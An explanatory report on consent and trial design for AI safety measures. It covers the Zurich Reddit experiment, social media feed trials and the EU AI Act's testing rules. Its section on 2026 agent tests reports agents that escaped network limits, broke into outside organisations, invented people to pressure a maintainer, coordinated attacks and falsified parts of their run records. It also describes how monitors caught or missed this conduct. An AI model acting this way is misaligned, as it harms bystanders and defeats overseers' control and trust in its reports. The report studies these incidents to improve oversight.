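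Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, rejects a general duty to tell patients when clinicians use machine learning. He warns that mandatory disclosure could harm patients by letting those responsible avoid accountability when they use a system badly. This is a danger if a hospital treats a notice as permission to be careless. But Hatherley is writing about doctors' use of these tools in general, and the case for disclosure is stronger in a trial, where researchers use the tool partly to find out whether it works. A notice also doesn't have to shift any responsibility to the patient.

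Alibaba could easily have told customers in both groups that an AI or a person might answer them. As with a general notice about watermarks, the comparison would have stayed fair even if the notice lowered ratings. If Alibaba planned to tell customers about the agent after launch, a trial with the notice would also have better predicted their reaction.

The notice should mention the supervisors too. Jacobson thought people felt comfortable confiding in Therabot because a bot would not judge them, and they might write differently if they knew a stranger would read their messages.

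## Feed experiments with and without consent

Researchers often argue that asking for consent makes a result useless, because people who know about an experiment stop behaving naturally. Three social media experiments that began in the second half of 2024 allow a comparison between trials with and without consent. Two American-led teams asked all of their subjects for permission, and a University of Zurich team asked none. The Zurich experiment measured how well AI can persuade people rather than testing a safety measure, but it shows how ethics review can fail on a live platform.

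### AI accounts in a debating forum

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. The Zurich team ran AI accounts there from November 2024 to March 2025 and described the results in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

The team randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. Generic replies came from language models that saw only the post. For personalised replies, the models also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The software wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and a model chose which one to publish.

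Personalised replies won deltas 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and the third kind 9%, compared with 3% for ordinary human comments. The AI replies were randomly assigned, so comparisons between them are fairly reliable, and they show no clear benefit from profiling people (the 95% confidence intervals are 13% to 25% with a profile and 12% to 23% without). The comparison with humans is weaker because there was no randomised human group. The team also excluded posts that their authors later deleted, which cut the sample from 1,061 to 478. Even if no AI reply to a deleted post had won a delta, the AI replies would still have averaged about 7%.

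The accounts also used false identities. In *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the forum's moderators listed examples in which the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

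Reddit later let the moderators release the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label 1,532 of them. In 42.9% the AI claimed an identity of its own, and in 64.7% it appealed to personal experience, which it can't have had. About two-thirds (67.2%) either claimed an identity or referred to someone else's, a category broad enough to include a comment that mentioned teenagers. Jaidka and Ahmed also found disagreement or correction in 93.3% of comments. They considered this far above the human norm, but the forum requires direct replies to a post to challenge its author, and they couldn't tell which comments were direct replies. Even so, invented identities were clearly routine, although the researchers who ran the experiment said that one of them had checked every comment for harmful or unethical content.

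The false identities also make the result harder to interpret. A survivor's testimony persuades people partly because of who is speaking, so the experiment can't show how much of the AI's success came from its arguments. Letting the AI lie made sense if the team wanted to know what a dishonest operator could achieve, but it made the study riskier. The bioethicist Samia Hurst said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have kept the study from being called low-risk.

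### "Unfeasible" with disclosure

The researchers told the moderators that disclosing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible". In their draft, they noted that many earlier persuasion studies had used paid participants who knew they were being observed. In a comment quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they added that malicious actors could already use the same technology at scale, so the benefits of studying it outweighed the risks.

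Evidence from live platforms may well differ from laboratory evidence. Jaidka and Ahmed cite a randomised trial by Salvi and colleagues (2024) in which an AI debater changed participants' attitudes more than human opponents did, but its advantage was smaller when it had no personal information about them. On Reddit, profiling made no detectable difference, though the sample was small.

However, this defence justifies secrecy only towards the people the AI was trying to persuade. Telling a few moderators in confidence would not have changed how authors reacted to the replies. The moderators say they would have refused permission, but that is not evidence that asking them would have spoiled the result. If researchers could skip consent whenever they expected a refusal, they would need to ask only the people they expected to agree.

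### An ethics committee without authority

According to the draft, the university's ethics committee approved the study. The university told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI anyway. The university said the committee's assessments were recommendations without legal force.

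The CMV Mod Team described two further weaknesses. The researchers had cited a provision that allowed group applications before the details of every study were settled, and they had switched from the "values based arguments" the committee had authorised to personalised ones without consulting it. The Common Rule generally requires researchers to get approval before making such a change. The Zurich committee had identified the main problems but had no power to make the researchers fix them. An AI company's internal ethics board would have the same weakness if it could only give advice.

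The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university, which formally warned the principal investigator but argued that the risks were minimal and the insights too important to suppress. The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" (quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands.

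The researchers then decided not to publish and later apologised, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). The university promised stricter reviews and said its committee would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

### Two teams that asked first

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski et al., 2024) tested whether hostile political posts on X make people dislike the opposing party. The experiment ran in the summer of 2024, and *Science* published the study in 2025. The researchers recruited US users through two survey platforms and paid them $20 for completing the study. After giving informed consent, participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to the researchers' server before displaying it. A language model on the server checked political posts for eight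 attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four.

For the first three days, the extension left feeds unchanged. Over the next week, it moved flagged posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another, and each group had its own control group. In all, 1,256 people completed the study. On a 100-degree scale, those who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). These effects are small and fairly uncertain. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while scrolling, and seeing more had the opposite effect, but the team found no significant effect on emotions in the final survey.

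The volunteers received "only essential information about the study's purpose". Afterwards, 74.2% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the extension had not made. Most of them therefore knew they were in an experiment but did not work out what it did.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues used a similar extension on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They tested five ranking algorithms, three of them chosen through a competition. One favoured constructive posts over insulting ones, and another added news from 95 credible and ideologically diverse sources. The ethics committee at the University of California, Berkeley approved the study, and all 9,386 participants gave informed consent but did not know which version of the feed they had.

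Across the five algorithms, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The team had chosen ten main outcomes in advance, so if the algorithms did nothing and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level. But Piccardi found an effect in the same direction, which makes this result more credible. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and about 20 seconds a day more on X.

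They also reported slightly worse experiences, especially with the algorithms that added news or challenged political stereotypes. Stray's team found this side effect because they could survey their participants. A company that measured only time spent on X might have missed it. The Zurich team could count deltas, but asking people during the experiment how they felt about the conversations, or whether they had really changed their minds, would have risked revealing the experiment.

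### What the volunteers can't show

Consent limited who took part. In Piccardi's study, about 22% of the 5,626 people who started the screening completed the trial, though many dropped out because they used a phone or an unsupported browser. In Stray's study, 17,095 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. The final survey received 3,739 responses. The sample also leaned left, with 62% identifying as Democrats or leaning Democratic.

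The comparisons may still be fair despite these losses, because both teams assigned people at random after they had agreed to take part, and neither found that more people dropped out of one group than another. It is less clear whether the results apply to people who didn't volunteer. Piccardi's team found no significant difference in the effect between Democrats and Republicans, so political imbalance may matter little in that study. Who volunteers would matter more in a trial of a safety measure if the people who most needed it didn't sign up.

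Suppose a monitor protects 20% of distressed users from a serious harm and has no effect on anyone else. If 5% of all users are distressed, it protects 1% of all users. But if only 1% of volunteers are distressed, it protects only 0.2% of trial participants. Researchers could correct for this by counting each distressed volunteer five times. In a trial the size of Stray's, however, the correction would depend on about 94 people, and distressed people who volunteer may still differ from those who don't.

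Knowing about a trial can also change people's behaviour. The comparison can stay fair if both groups change equally, as with a notice about watermarks. The problem is greater when the knowledge changes how people respond to the measure being tested. For example, users who learn what a filter blocks may try to get around it, but only the treated group has a working filter.

The browser extension limited what these trials could do. It couldn't change feeds in mobile apps, where most social media use happens. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* explains that researchers have limited access to the posts a platform considers showing, so Piccardi's team had to use hostile posts from other volunteers' feeds. Neither trial could show how people would change what they post if a platform rewarded different content. An extension could similarly hide a chatbot's dangerous replies, but it couldn't test a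 new way of training the model.

A platform could avoid many of these limits by asking its own users for consent and making the change inside its app. The hypothetical monitor trial with 100 conversations per user needed about 560,000 people. Survey companies would struggle to supply that many, but a service with 500 million weekly users would have five million volunteers if 1% agreed.

### Partial disclosure and debriefing

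The Belmont commission accepted that people can sometimes agree to take part in research without knowing everything in advance. In such a trial, the company tells participants the risks beforehand and promises to explain the rest afterwards. When the trial ends, it tells them what it withheld and why, and lets them remove their data.

A notice that keeps the chat monitor's triggers secret should still warn users that the monitor could wrongly block some replies. Saying only that the company was "improving the experience" would not be enough.

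Piccardi's trial shows why participants need to know the risks. Volunteers might reasonably want to know that their feed could become more hostile, even if they don't know which group they will be in. The group that saw more hostile posts also needed its own justification. That group helped show that such posts cause animosity, but the team could have tested the remedy, showing people fewer hostile posts, without it.

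Debriefing matters even more when researchers have not asked for consent. Hurst told Horizons that researchers should inform people as soon as possible, explain why they did not ask and offer to exclude their data. The Zurich team told the moderators but not the users, according to 404 Media. Users had to wait 40 days for the moderators' announcement, and some may never have seen it. The researchers could have sent a private message to every author who still had an account. They would also have needed to post a public notice for other people who had read the comments.

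Debriefing can also bias the results if people then withdraw their data. If 10% of the treated group withdraw in anger but only 1% of the control group do, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. Researchers should therefore report how many people withdrew from each group. Debriefing also can't undo every harm, such as the embarrassment of having confided in a fake abuse survivor.

### When individual consent is not enough

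Even if every post author had agreed to the Reddit experiment, they could not have consented for other members, who would still have read and believed the AI's invented stories. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, asked whether members could still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could fulfil its purpose without that trust.

Trials with informed consent can also involve people who haven't consented. Stray's team collected 196 million items from its participants' feeds, most of them probably written by other people. Asking every author for consent would have been impractical, but the researchers could reduce the privacy risk by deleting names and limiting how long they kept the text.

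Hurst argues that researchers who experiment within a community need permission from whoever is responsible for it. She compares the forum to a school, where researchers would ask the administration before starting a study. The moderators fit this role fairly well because they enforce rules that protect the members. One of them told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers, especially those who approached them first. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future research guidelines may need to include community consultation and explicitly ban identity impersonation in forums like this one.

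But a community's leaders may have their own reasons to refuse. Moderators might block a study of unfair moderation, and a company might block one that could expose a dangerous product. TikTok would have had little reason to welcome an outside study of its fake reset button. Researchers should need less permission to observe a community than to intervene in it, although observation can also cause distress. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a team that said it had ethics approval but still retracted its paper and apologised for distressing the community it had studied.

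A company testing an AI moderation tool on a forum could ask the moderators first, announce the trial to members and randomly choose which discussions use the tool. The moderators could see complaints as they arrived and switch the tool off. Members who disliked the trial could leave, but that may mean losing friends or a source of support, so the company should also let them choose discussions without the tool. If a school or workplace tests a safety feature in its chatbot, pupils or employees may not be free to leave at all, and permission from the head teacher or employer would not replace their own consent.

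## Agent tests in 2026 that reached outside parties

Several tests of AI agents in 2026 affected outsiders. An agent is an AI system that works through a task on its own, for example by running programs or using websites. These agents broke into companies' systems and put pressure on a real software maintainer. Nobody could have warned the outsiders, as moderators can warn a forum's members about an experiment, because the testers didn't expect the agents to reach them. Three of the four tests measured how well agents could hack and were not trials of a safety technique. The fourth comes closest to such a trial, because OpenAI built a new monitor after an agent misbehaved and then tried it out in its own offices.

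### OpenAI's monitored redeployment

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong when the company let some of its staff use a model designed to work alone for very long periods. One task involved a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules asked for public entries on GitHub. The model got past the limits on its internet access and posted an entry there. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The idea probably helped those contestants, but OpenAI could not have taken it back if it had been dangerous.

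After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. The company's existing controls mostly checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of individually acceptable actions that together did something nobody would approve. A new monitor checks the whole sequence. If it finds signs that the model is evading a limit, it can pause the session and alert the employee, who decides whether to continue.

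OpenAI tested the monitor by re-running the model in "a small set" of situations where it had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported having seen no serious evasion since.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI did not publish the number of re-runs, the share of bad actions the monitor caught, or how often it interrupted legitimate work. OpenAI says it has been tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so there must have been some false alarms. OpenAI also retrained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the later good behaviour came from the monitor and how much from the retraining.

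The judgment that the missed actions were minor is also questionable. In one, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on that machine. The command happened to time out, but that did not make the potential harm less severe.

The weeks without serious evasion are hard to interpret too, because OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions they included. By the 3/*n* rule, even 300 independent sessions with no cases would be consistent with a rate of 1%. OpenAI would also tend to overlook any cases that the monitor missed.

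OpenAI could fill this gap by having staff read a random sample of unflagged sessions, without switching the monitor off for anyone. Suppose the monitor flags 100 of 5,000 sessions, 40 of them correctly, and staff find two missed cases in a random 500 of the 4,900 unflagged sessions. That suggests about 20 missed cases in all, so the monitor catches roughly two-thirds of cases. With only two missed cases in the sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 94%, so staff would have to read many more sessions to get a useful figure.

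### Three tests of hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, left agents' internet access open and turned off the developers' misuse filters to find out the most that current agents could do in a cyberattack. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 offered malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also tried to get other people to run harmful files. AISI found no resulting harm, but it conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

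Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs. AISI tested it in 43 runs, so the rate was 21%, but this is a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and reused. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution.

During cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models broke into the systems of three organisations. At one, they gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another test, a model published a malicious software package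 that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour and took credentials from a security company. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

These incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Over the whole programme, that rate was enough to harm three organisations that had nothing to do with the tests, though a reviewer who considered one run at a time would have called the risk negligible.

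The false statement in the prompt probably contributed, because it gave the models a reason to think that nothing they did could hurt anyone. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is the opposite, that a model will behave better in a test. One model continued its attack even after it had identified the target as real in its written reasoning. Another suspected that it was on the real internet but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest model stopped, but Anthropic cautions that three incidents can't establish whether newer models behave better.

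The largest incident came from an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents offline and isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them still exchanged messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts belonging to customers of other services. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack, it acknowledged that it had not switched on the monitoring developed for its long-running model, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without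 safeguards.

### How long outsiders waited

All the outside parties these tests affected were bystanders, and most depended on the tester to tell them what had happened.

| Tester | First affected | Tester discovered it | Tester told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | GitHub before 4 August; others, no date given |
| Anthropic | April | 23–24 July | 27 July; one organisation still not reached on 30 July |
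| OpenAI | 11 July (Hugging Face) | 19–20 July | 20 July (Hugging Face) |

AISI announced its incident on 4 August, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. AISI had worked with GitHub to inform the people its agents had approached. Its staff had shut down the runs within about an hour of the first alert, but by then the agents had been active for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no live monitoring of this test.

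Most of the delay at Anthropic and OpenAI came before the companies knew what had happened. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, which went as far back as April. Anthropic itself found the intrusions only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its old records. A promise of prompt notification would have helped these organisations little unless someone was also reading the logs.

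Even after discovery, Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to contact the organisations. A company whose credentials have been stolen needs to change them at once, so testers could decide beforehand who will call the affected organisations, at any hour. Some of those affected may be hard to identify. Anthropic told the security company and the operators of the software registry about the malicious package, but it does not say whether it traced the owners of the other systems that ran the package.

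Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether any OpenAI data was affected. OpenAI's staff did not connect the intrusion to their company's own testing until 20 July.

In the meantime, Hugging Face's investigators had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI services, but the services' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The investigators switched to a model they could run on their own machines. A count of refused users in a filter's own trial might well miss this problem, because people defending a system send requests that look just like an attacker's.

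Late warnings also meant that other testers missed a chance to check their own work. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but AISI's agents were still approaching real people from 25 to 28 July. AISI later admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Drug companies have to warn all their investigators about serious unexpected reactions. A similar direct warning to everyone running hacking tests might have persuaded AISI to cut off its agents' internet access in time.

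### Stopping without a rule

OpenAI had several chances to stop its tests before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sums up the company's report as a list of signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to ExploitGym, and they found that agents were using an internal service to communicate. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

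A week later, the agents' activity disabled that service. OpenAI took it offline, repaired the flaws it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not yet understand that the agents had been working together. By the next day, the agents had found a new way to communicate.

The restart was arguably a worse mistake than the decision of 27 June. OpenAI had fixed the software but had not explained the agents' behaviour, which had made the software fail. A trial plan should therefore set conditions for restarting as well as stopping. The team might have to explain what caused the problem and then run a few closely watched agents before launching thousands.

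OpenAI quickly began stopping the ExploitGym runs after a further security alert on 19 July, before it knew of any link to Hugging Face. The next day it found evidence of a link and blocked anyone from running the test again. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the family of models responsible, though it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. AISI had also cut off internal access to its most capable models. These decisions were sensible, but none of the three organisations described a threshold set in advance that required them.

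The same is true of the wider pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had suspended reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while it sought "more evidence of alignment" (quoted in Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). TechSpot reported that much of the work on its next model, Astra, would stay suspended until it met requirements such as network isolation and simulated attacks. An outsider could in principle check whether a network is isolated, but it was up to OpenAI to decide how much evidence of alignment was enough.

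Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner welcomed the pause and argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that nothing guarantees they will. A company that writes its own restart conditions during a pause will face commercial pressure to make them easy to meet.

OpenAI did follow a published rule in one case. On 7 August it slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. Its Preparedness Framework, a public policy on dangerous capabilities, required the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A capability threshold can apply before anyone is hurt, but it gives the staff on call no instructions for a test that has already begun to affect outsiders.

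OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a new rule for the most severe alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff had confirmed that the activity was real, so under this rule they would have been expected to stop the test if the alert had counted as severe. The company also plans to clarify who may stop a test and who may approve a restart.

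OpenAI believes that its current monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but the company improved the monitors' ability to spot such behaviour while investigating the incident, which gives them an advantage they would not have against a new kind of failure. OpenAI has not published the monitors' false alarm rate. The company also received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the test continue.

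### Outside review after the event

OpenAI brought in outsiders after the tests, whereas a safety monitoring board would have seen the agents' records while the tests were running. Two people from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual runs. This was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools they described as often unreliable.

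OpenAI first said that the agents had carried out the attack to get the answers to the test. After the review, METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had found each answer. Hiding the answers better would not have removed that reason for the attack.

METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A trial of a monitor that reads such records would therefore need a second log that the agent can't alter, and the researchers would have to compare the records against it.

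The terms of the review limited what it could conclude. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the omissions METR noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes or the earlier incidents in training, so the reviewers did not judge how the company had handled the signs in May or whether its new rules would work.

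METR also wrote that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. Any reviewer who depends on an invitation, including an evaluator embedded in a company, will face the same pressure.

METR has since called for fuller investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's planned fixes address the cause. The Decoder reports that METR thinks this could take weeks or months. Anthropic and AISI both said they were talking to METR about reviews of their own incidents. A developer could agree the terms of such a review before a test begins, when neither side knows what the investigators would find.

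## The EU AI Act's rules for testing in real-world conditions

European law already requires some developers to agree on the terms of a trial with an outside authority before starting it. Article 60 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets the conditions for testing certain AI systems on real people before release, and Article 61 requires those people's consent. Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026. Lawmakers designed them for unfinished products, so they cover few of the trials that companies run on systems already in use.

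### What counts as a test

Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and policing. Before releasing such a system, its provider (usually the developer) must show that it meets requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. Article 60 lets providers test a system on real people before they have shown this.

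The Act, as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. The test must aim to gather reliable data and check whether the system conforms to the Act. It does not count as releasing the system if the provider meets all the conditions, but otherwise an authority could treat it as releasing a product that breaks the law.

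### Getting permission

The provider writes a testing plan that describes the objectives, methods, location, population, duration and monitoring. It sends the plan to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act in the country where the test will take place. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the provider can treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires express authorisation.

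This rule protects providers from slow officials, but it also means that a risky trial could begin without anyone outside the company having read the plan. Under the Common Rule, by contrast, an ethics committee's silence never counts as approval. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, acknowledges that countries had been late in setting up their authorities, so the risk may be greatest in the first few years. Article 60 does not itself require an ethics review, but it leaves in place any that other laws require.

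The provider must also register the test in an EU database, with a summary of the plan, and update the entry if it suspends or ends the test. For most systems, only the authorities and the European Commission can see the entry unless the provider agrees to make it public. The provider must report the final outcome to the authority but does not have to publish it.

A provider based outside the EU needs a legal representative there. If other organisations will use the system during the test, the provider must tell them everything relevant to their decision to take part and sign an agreement with them about who is responsible for what.

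A test may last only as long as it needs to, up to six months. The provider can extend it by another six months by notifying the authority beforehand and explaining why. A year is long enough to measure common errors but often too short to measure rare harms.

### Consent and the right to leave

Article 61 requires the provider to obtain a person's consent before they take part. The provider must explain the purpose of the test, its possible inconvenience, how long the person will participate and how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded. It must also give the test's registration number and a contact. The person receives a copy of the dated consent record.

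The list mentions "inconvenience" but not risk. The Act's general definition of informed consent fills this gap by requiring that people know about every aspect of the test relevant to their decision. *Recital 141*, in the Act's preamble, adds that this consent is separate from any consent that data protection law requires.

Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and they can demand the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. Leaving does not affect what the provider has already done. A company could therefore delete the records of someone who left but keep an anonymous count of errors. This matters because people the system has treated badly may be the most likely to leave.

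For the tests it covers, the Act is stricter about consent than the Common Rule, because it has no general waiver for studies with minimal risk. The only exception is for law enforcement, when asking for consent would make the test impossible. Even then, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved, and the tester must delete their personal data afterwards. Detaining someone because of an experimental alert would almost certainly break the first condition, so a police force would mostly have to run such a system as a shadow deployment. A private company trying to detect users who want to build weapons can't use the exception.

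The provider must also ensure appropriate protection for participants who are vulnerable because of their age or disability. This clearly covers children but may not cover adults in a temporary crisis, whom a safety monitor may be meant to help.

### Decisions that people can undo

Article 60 requires that the provider be able to effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This is one of the article's most useful conditions because it limits the harm a bad decision can do. However, reversing a decision does not always undo its effects. A recruiter can reconsider a rejected applicant while the job is still open, but if a chatbot wrongly blocks an answer that someone needs in an emergency, releasing it an hour later may be too late.

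Both the provider and any organisation using the system must have the test overseen by qualified people with the training, capacity and authority to do the job. A junior employee who can see a problem but can't stop the test would therefore not be enough.

If a serious incident occurs, the provider must reduce the danger immediately, or else suspend or end the test. Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must normally report a serious incident to the authority within 15 days, or within 10 days after a death. It must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system if the test ends.

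The authority can inspect a test without warning, order changes or stop it. The provider remains liable for any damage under ordinary liability law. Bystanders may also be able to claim compensation under that law, but the rules on consent and withdrawal protect only the people who take part.

### Testing inside a sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a provider develops and tests a new system under an authority's supervision for a limited time. Articles 57 and 58 allow a sandbox to include tests on real people. The provider and the authority must agree on a plan and safeguards for these tests, so the authority can't approve them by leaving a request unanswered for 30 days.

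A provider in a sandbox gets regular advice and, at the end, a report that can speed up the system's later assessment. If the provider follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority can't fine it for breaking the Act, although it must still pay for any damage it causes. Article 59 also allows some public-interest projects in a sandbox to reuse, under strict conditions, personal data collected for another purpose. A health service might use old patient records this way to test a monitor before trying it on patients.

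Tests on real people inside a sandbox must still generally comply with Article 60, including its consent rule. The authority may waive the time limit and the condition that protects people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. It must still agree on appropriate safeguards, but a careful authority would have little reason to waive the condition on vulnerable people.

### What the Omnibus changed

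The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It extended Article 60, which had covered the uses in Annex III, to high-risk AI in a list of regulated products that includes medical devices, toys and lifts. A new Article 60a lets EU countries permit similar tests of AI in products on a second list, which includes cars, aircraft and industrial machinery. A country that does so must require the tester and an authority to agree on a plan.

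Article 60a keeps most of Article 60's conditions, including consent, but omits the one on reversibility. This may be unavoidable, since nobody can undo the effects of a car braking too late. But where a single mistake can kill, the test plan has to include other protection, such as a safety driver or an empty road.

The Omnibus left Article 61 unchanged but requires sandbox plans to include the plan for any real-world test. It also gives each country until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox in operation, a year later than before, and allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to run a sandbox for the systems it supervises. These include most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Article 60 still requires providers to send their testing plans to a national authority, so a company testing a hiring tool built on its own model would be wise to contact both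 that authority and the AI Office.

The delay to the high-risk requirements may be the most important change for testing. They will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. The rules for testing have therefore come into effect before the requirements that systems are meant to be tested against. The rule that classifies systems as high-risk is also delayed, so a provider could argue that Article 60 doesn't bind it yet.

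### A monitor on a hiring system

Suppose a company has built, but not released, a system that ranks job applications and a monitor that sends suspicious rejections to a recruiter. It wants to process half the applications at employers in France and Germany with the ranking system alone, and half with the monitor added.

Article 60 was made for this kind of trial. The company submits its plan in both countries and signs agreements with the employers. Applicants in both groups must consent, because an unreleased system ranks even the control group. Consent must also be freely given, which is difficult to ensure when people want a job. The employers could have a recruiter assess anyone who refuses, and hide the refusal from whoever makes the final hiring decision.

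To meet the reversibility condition, recruiters could reread every rejected application before the employer fills the job. They would restore any good candidates from either group and record those rejections as the system's mistakes. This rereading would protect the applicants and provide the trial's main outcome. Applicants in the control group would lose some time but not a chance at the job.

If the monitor cuts wrongful rejections of qualified applicants from 5% to 2.5%, the company needs about 900 qualified applicants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 200 consent each month across both groups, the trial would take nine months, so the company would have to extend it once.

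Article 60 covers only tests before release. If the ranking system is already on the market, whether adding the monitor counts as a test depends on how much it changes the system. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. According to the Act's preamble, such a change makes the product a new system. Article 60 could then cover a test of the new version before its release. If the change is not substantial, the company can compare versions on live applicants without obtaining their consent under Article 61, although data protection and employment law still apply.

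A provider can also describe future monitors in its original assessment, so that adding one later is a planned change. This makes safety improvements easier, but it also lets the provider avoid the consent rule. A monitor that evaluates applicants itself might need separate treatment, because it could be a high-risk system in its own right.

### The same monitor on a chatbot

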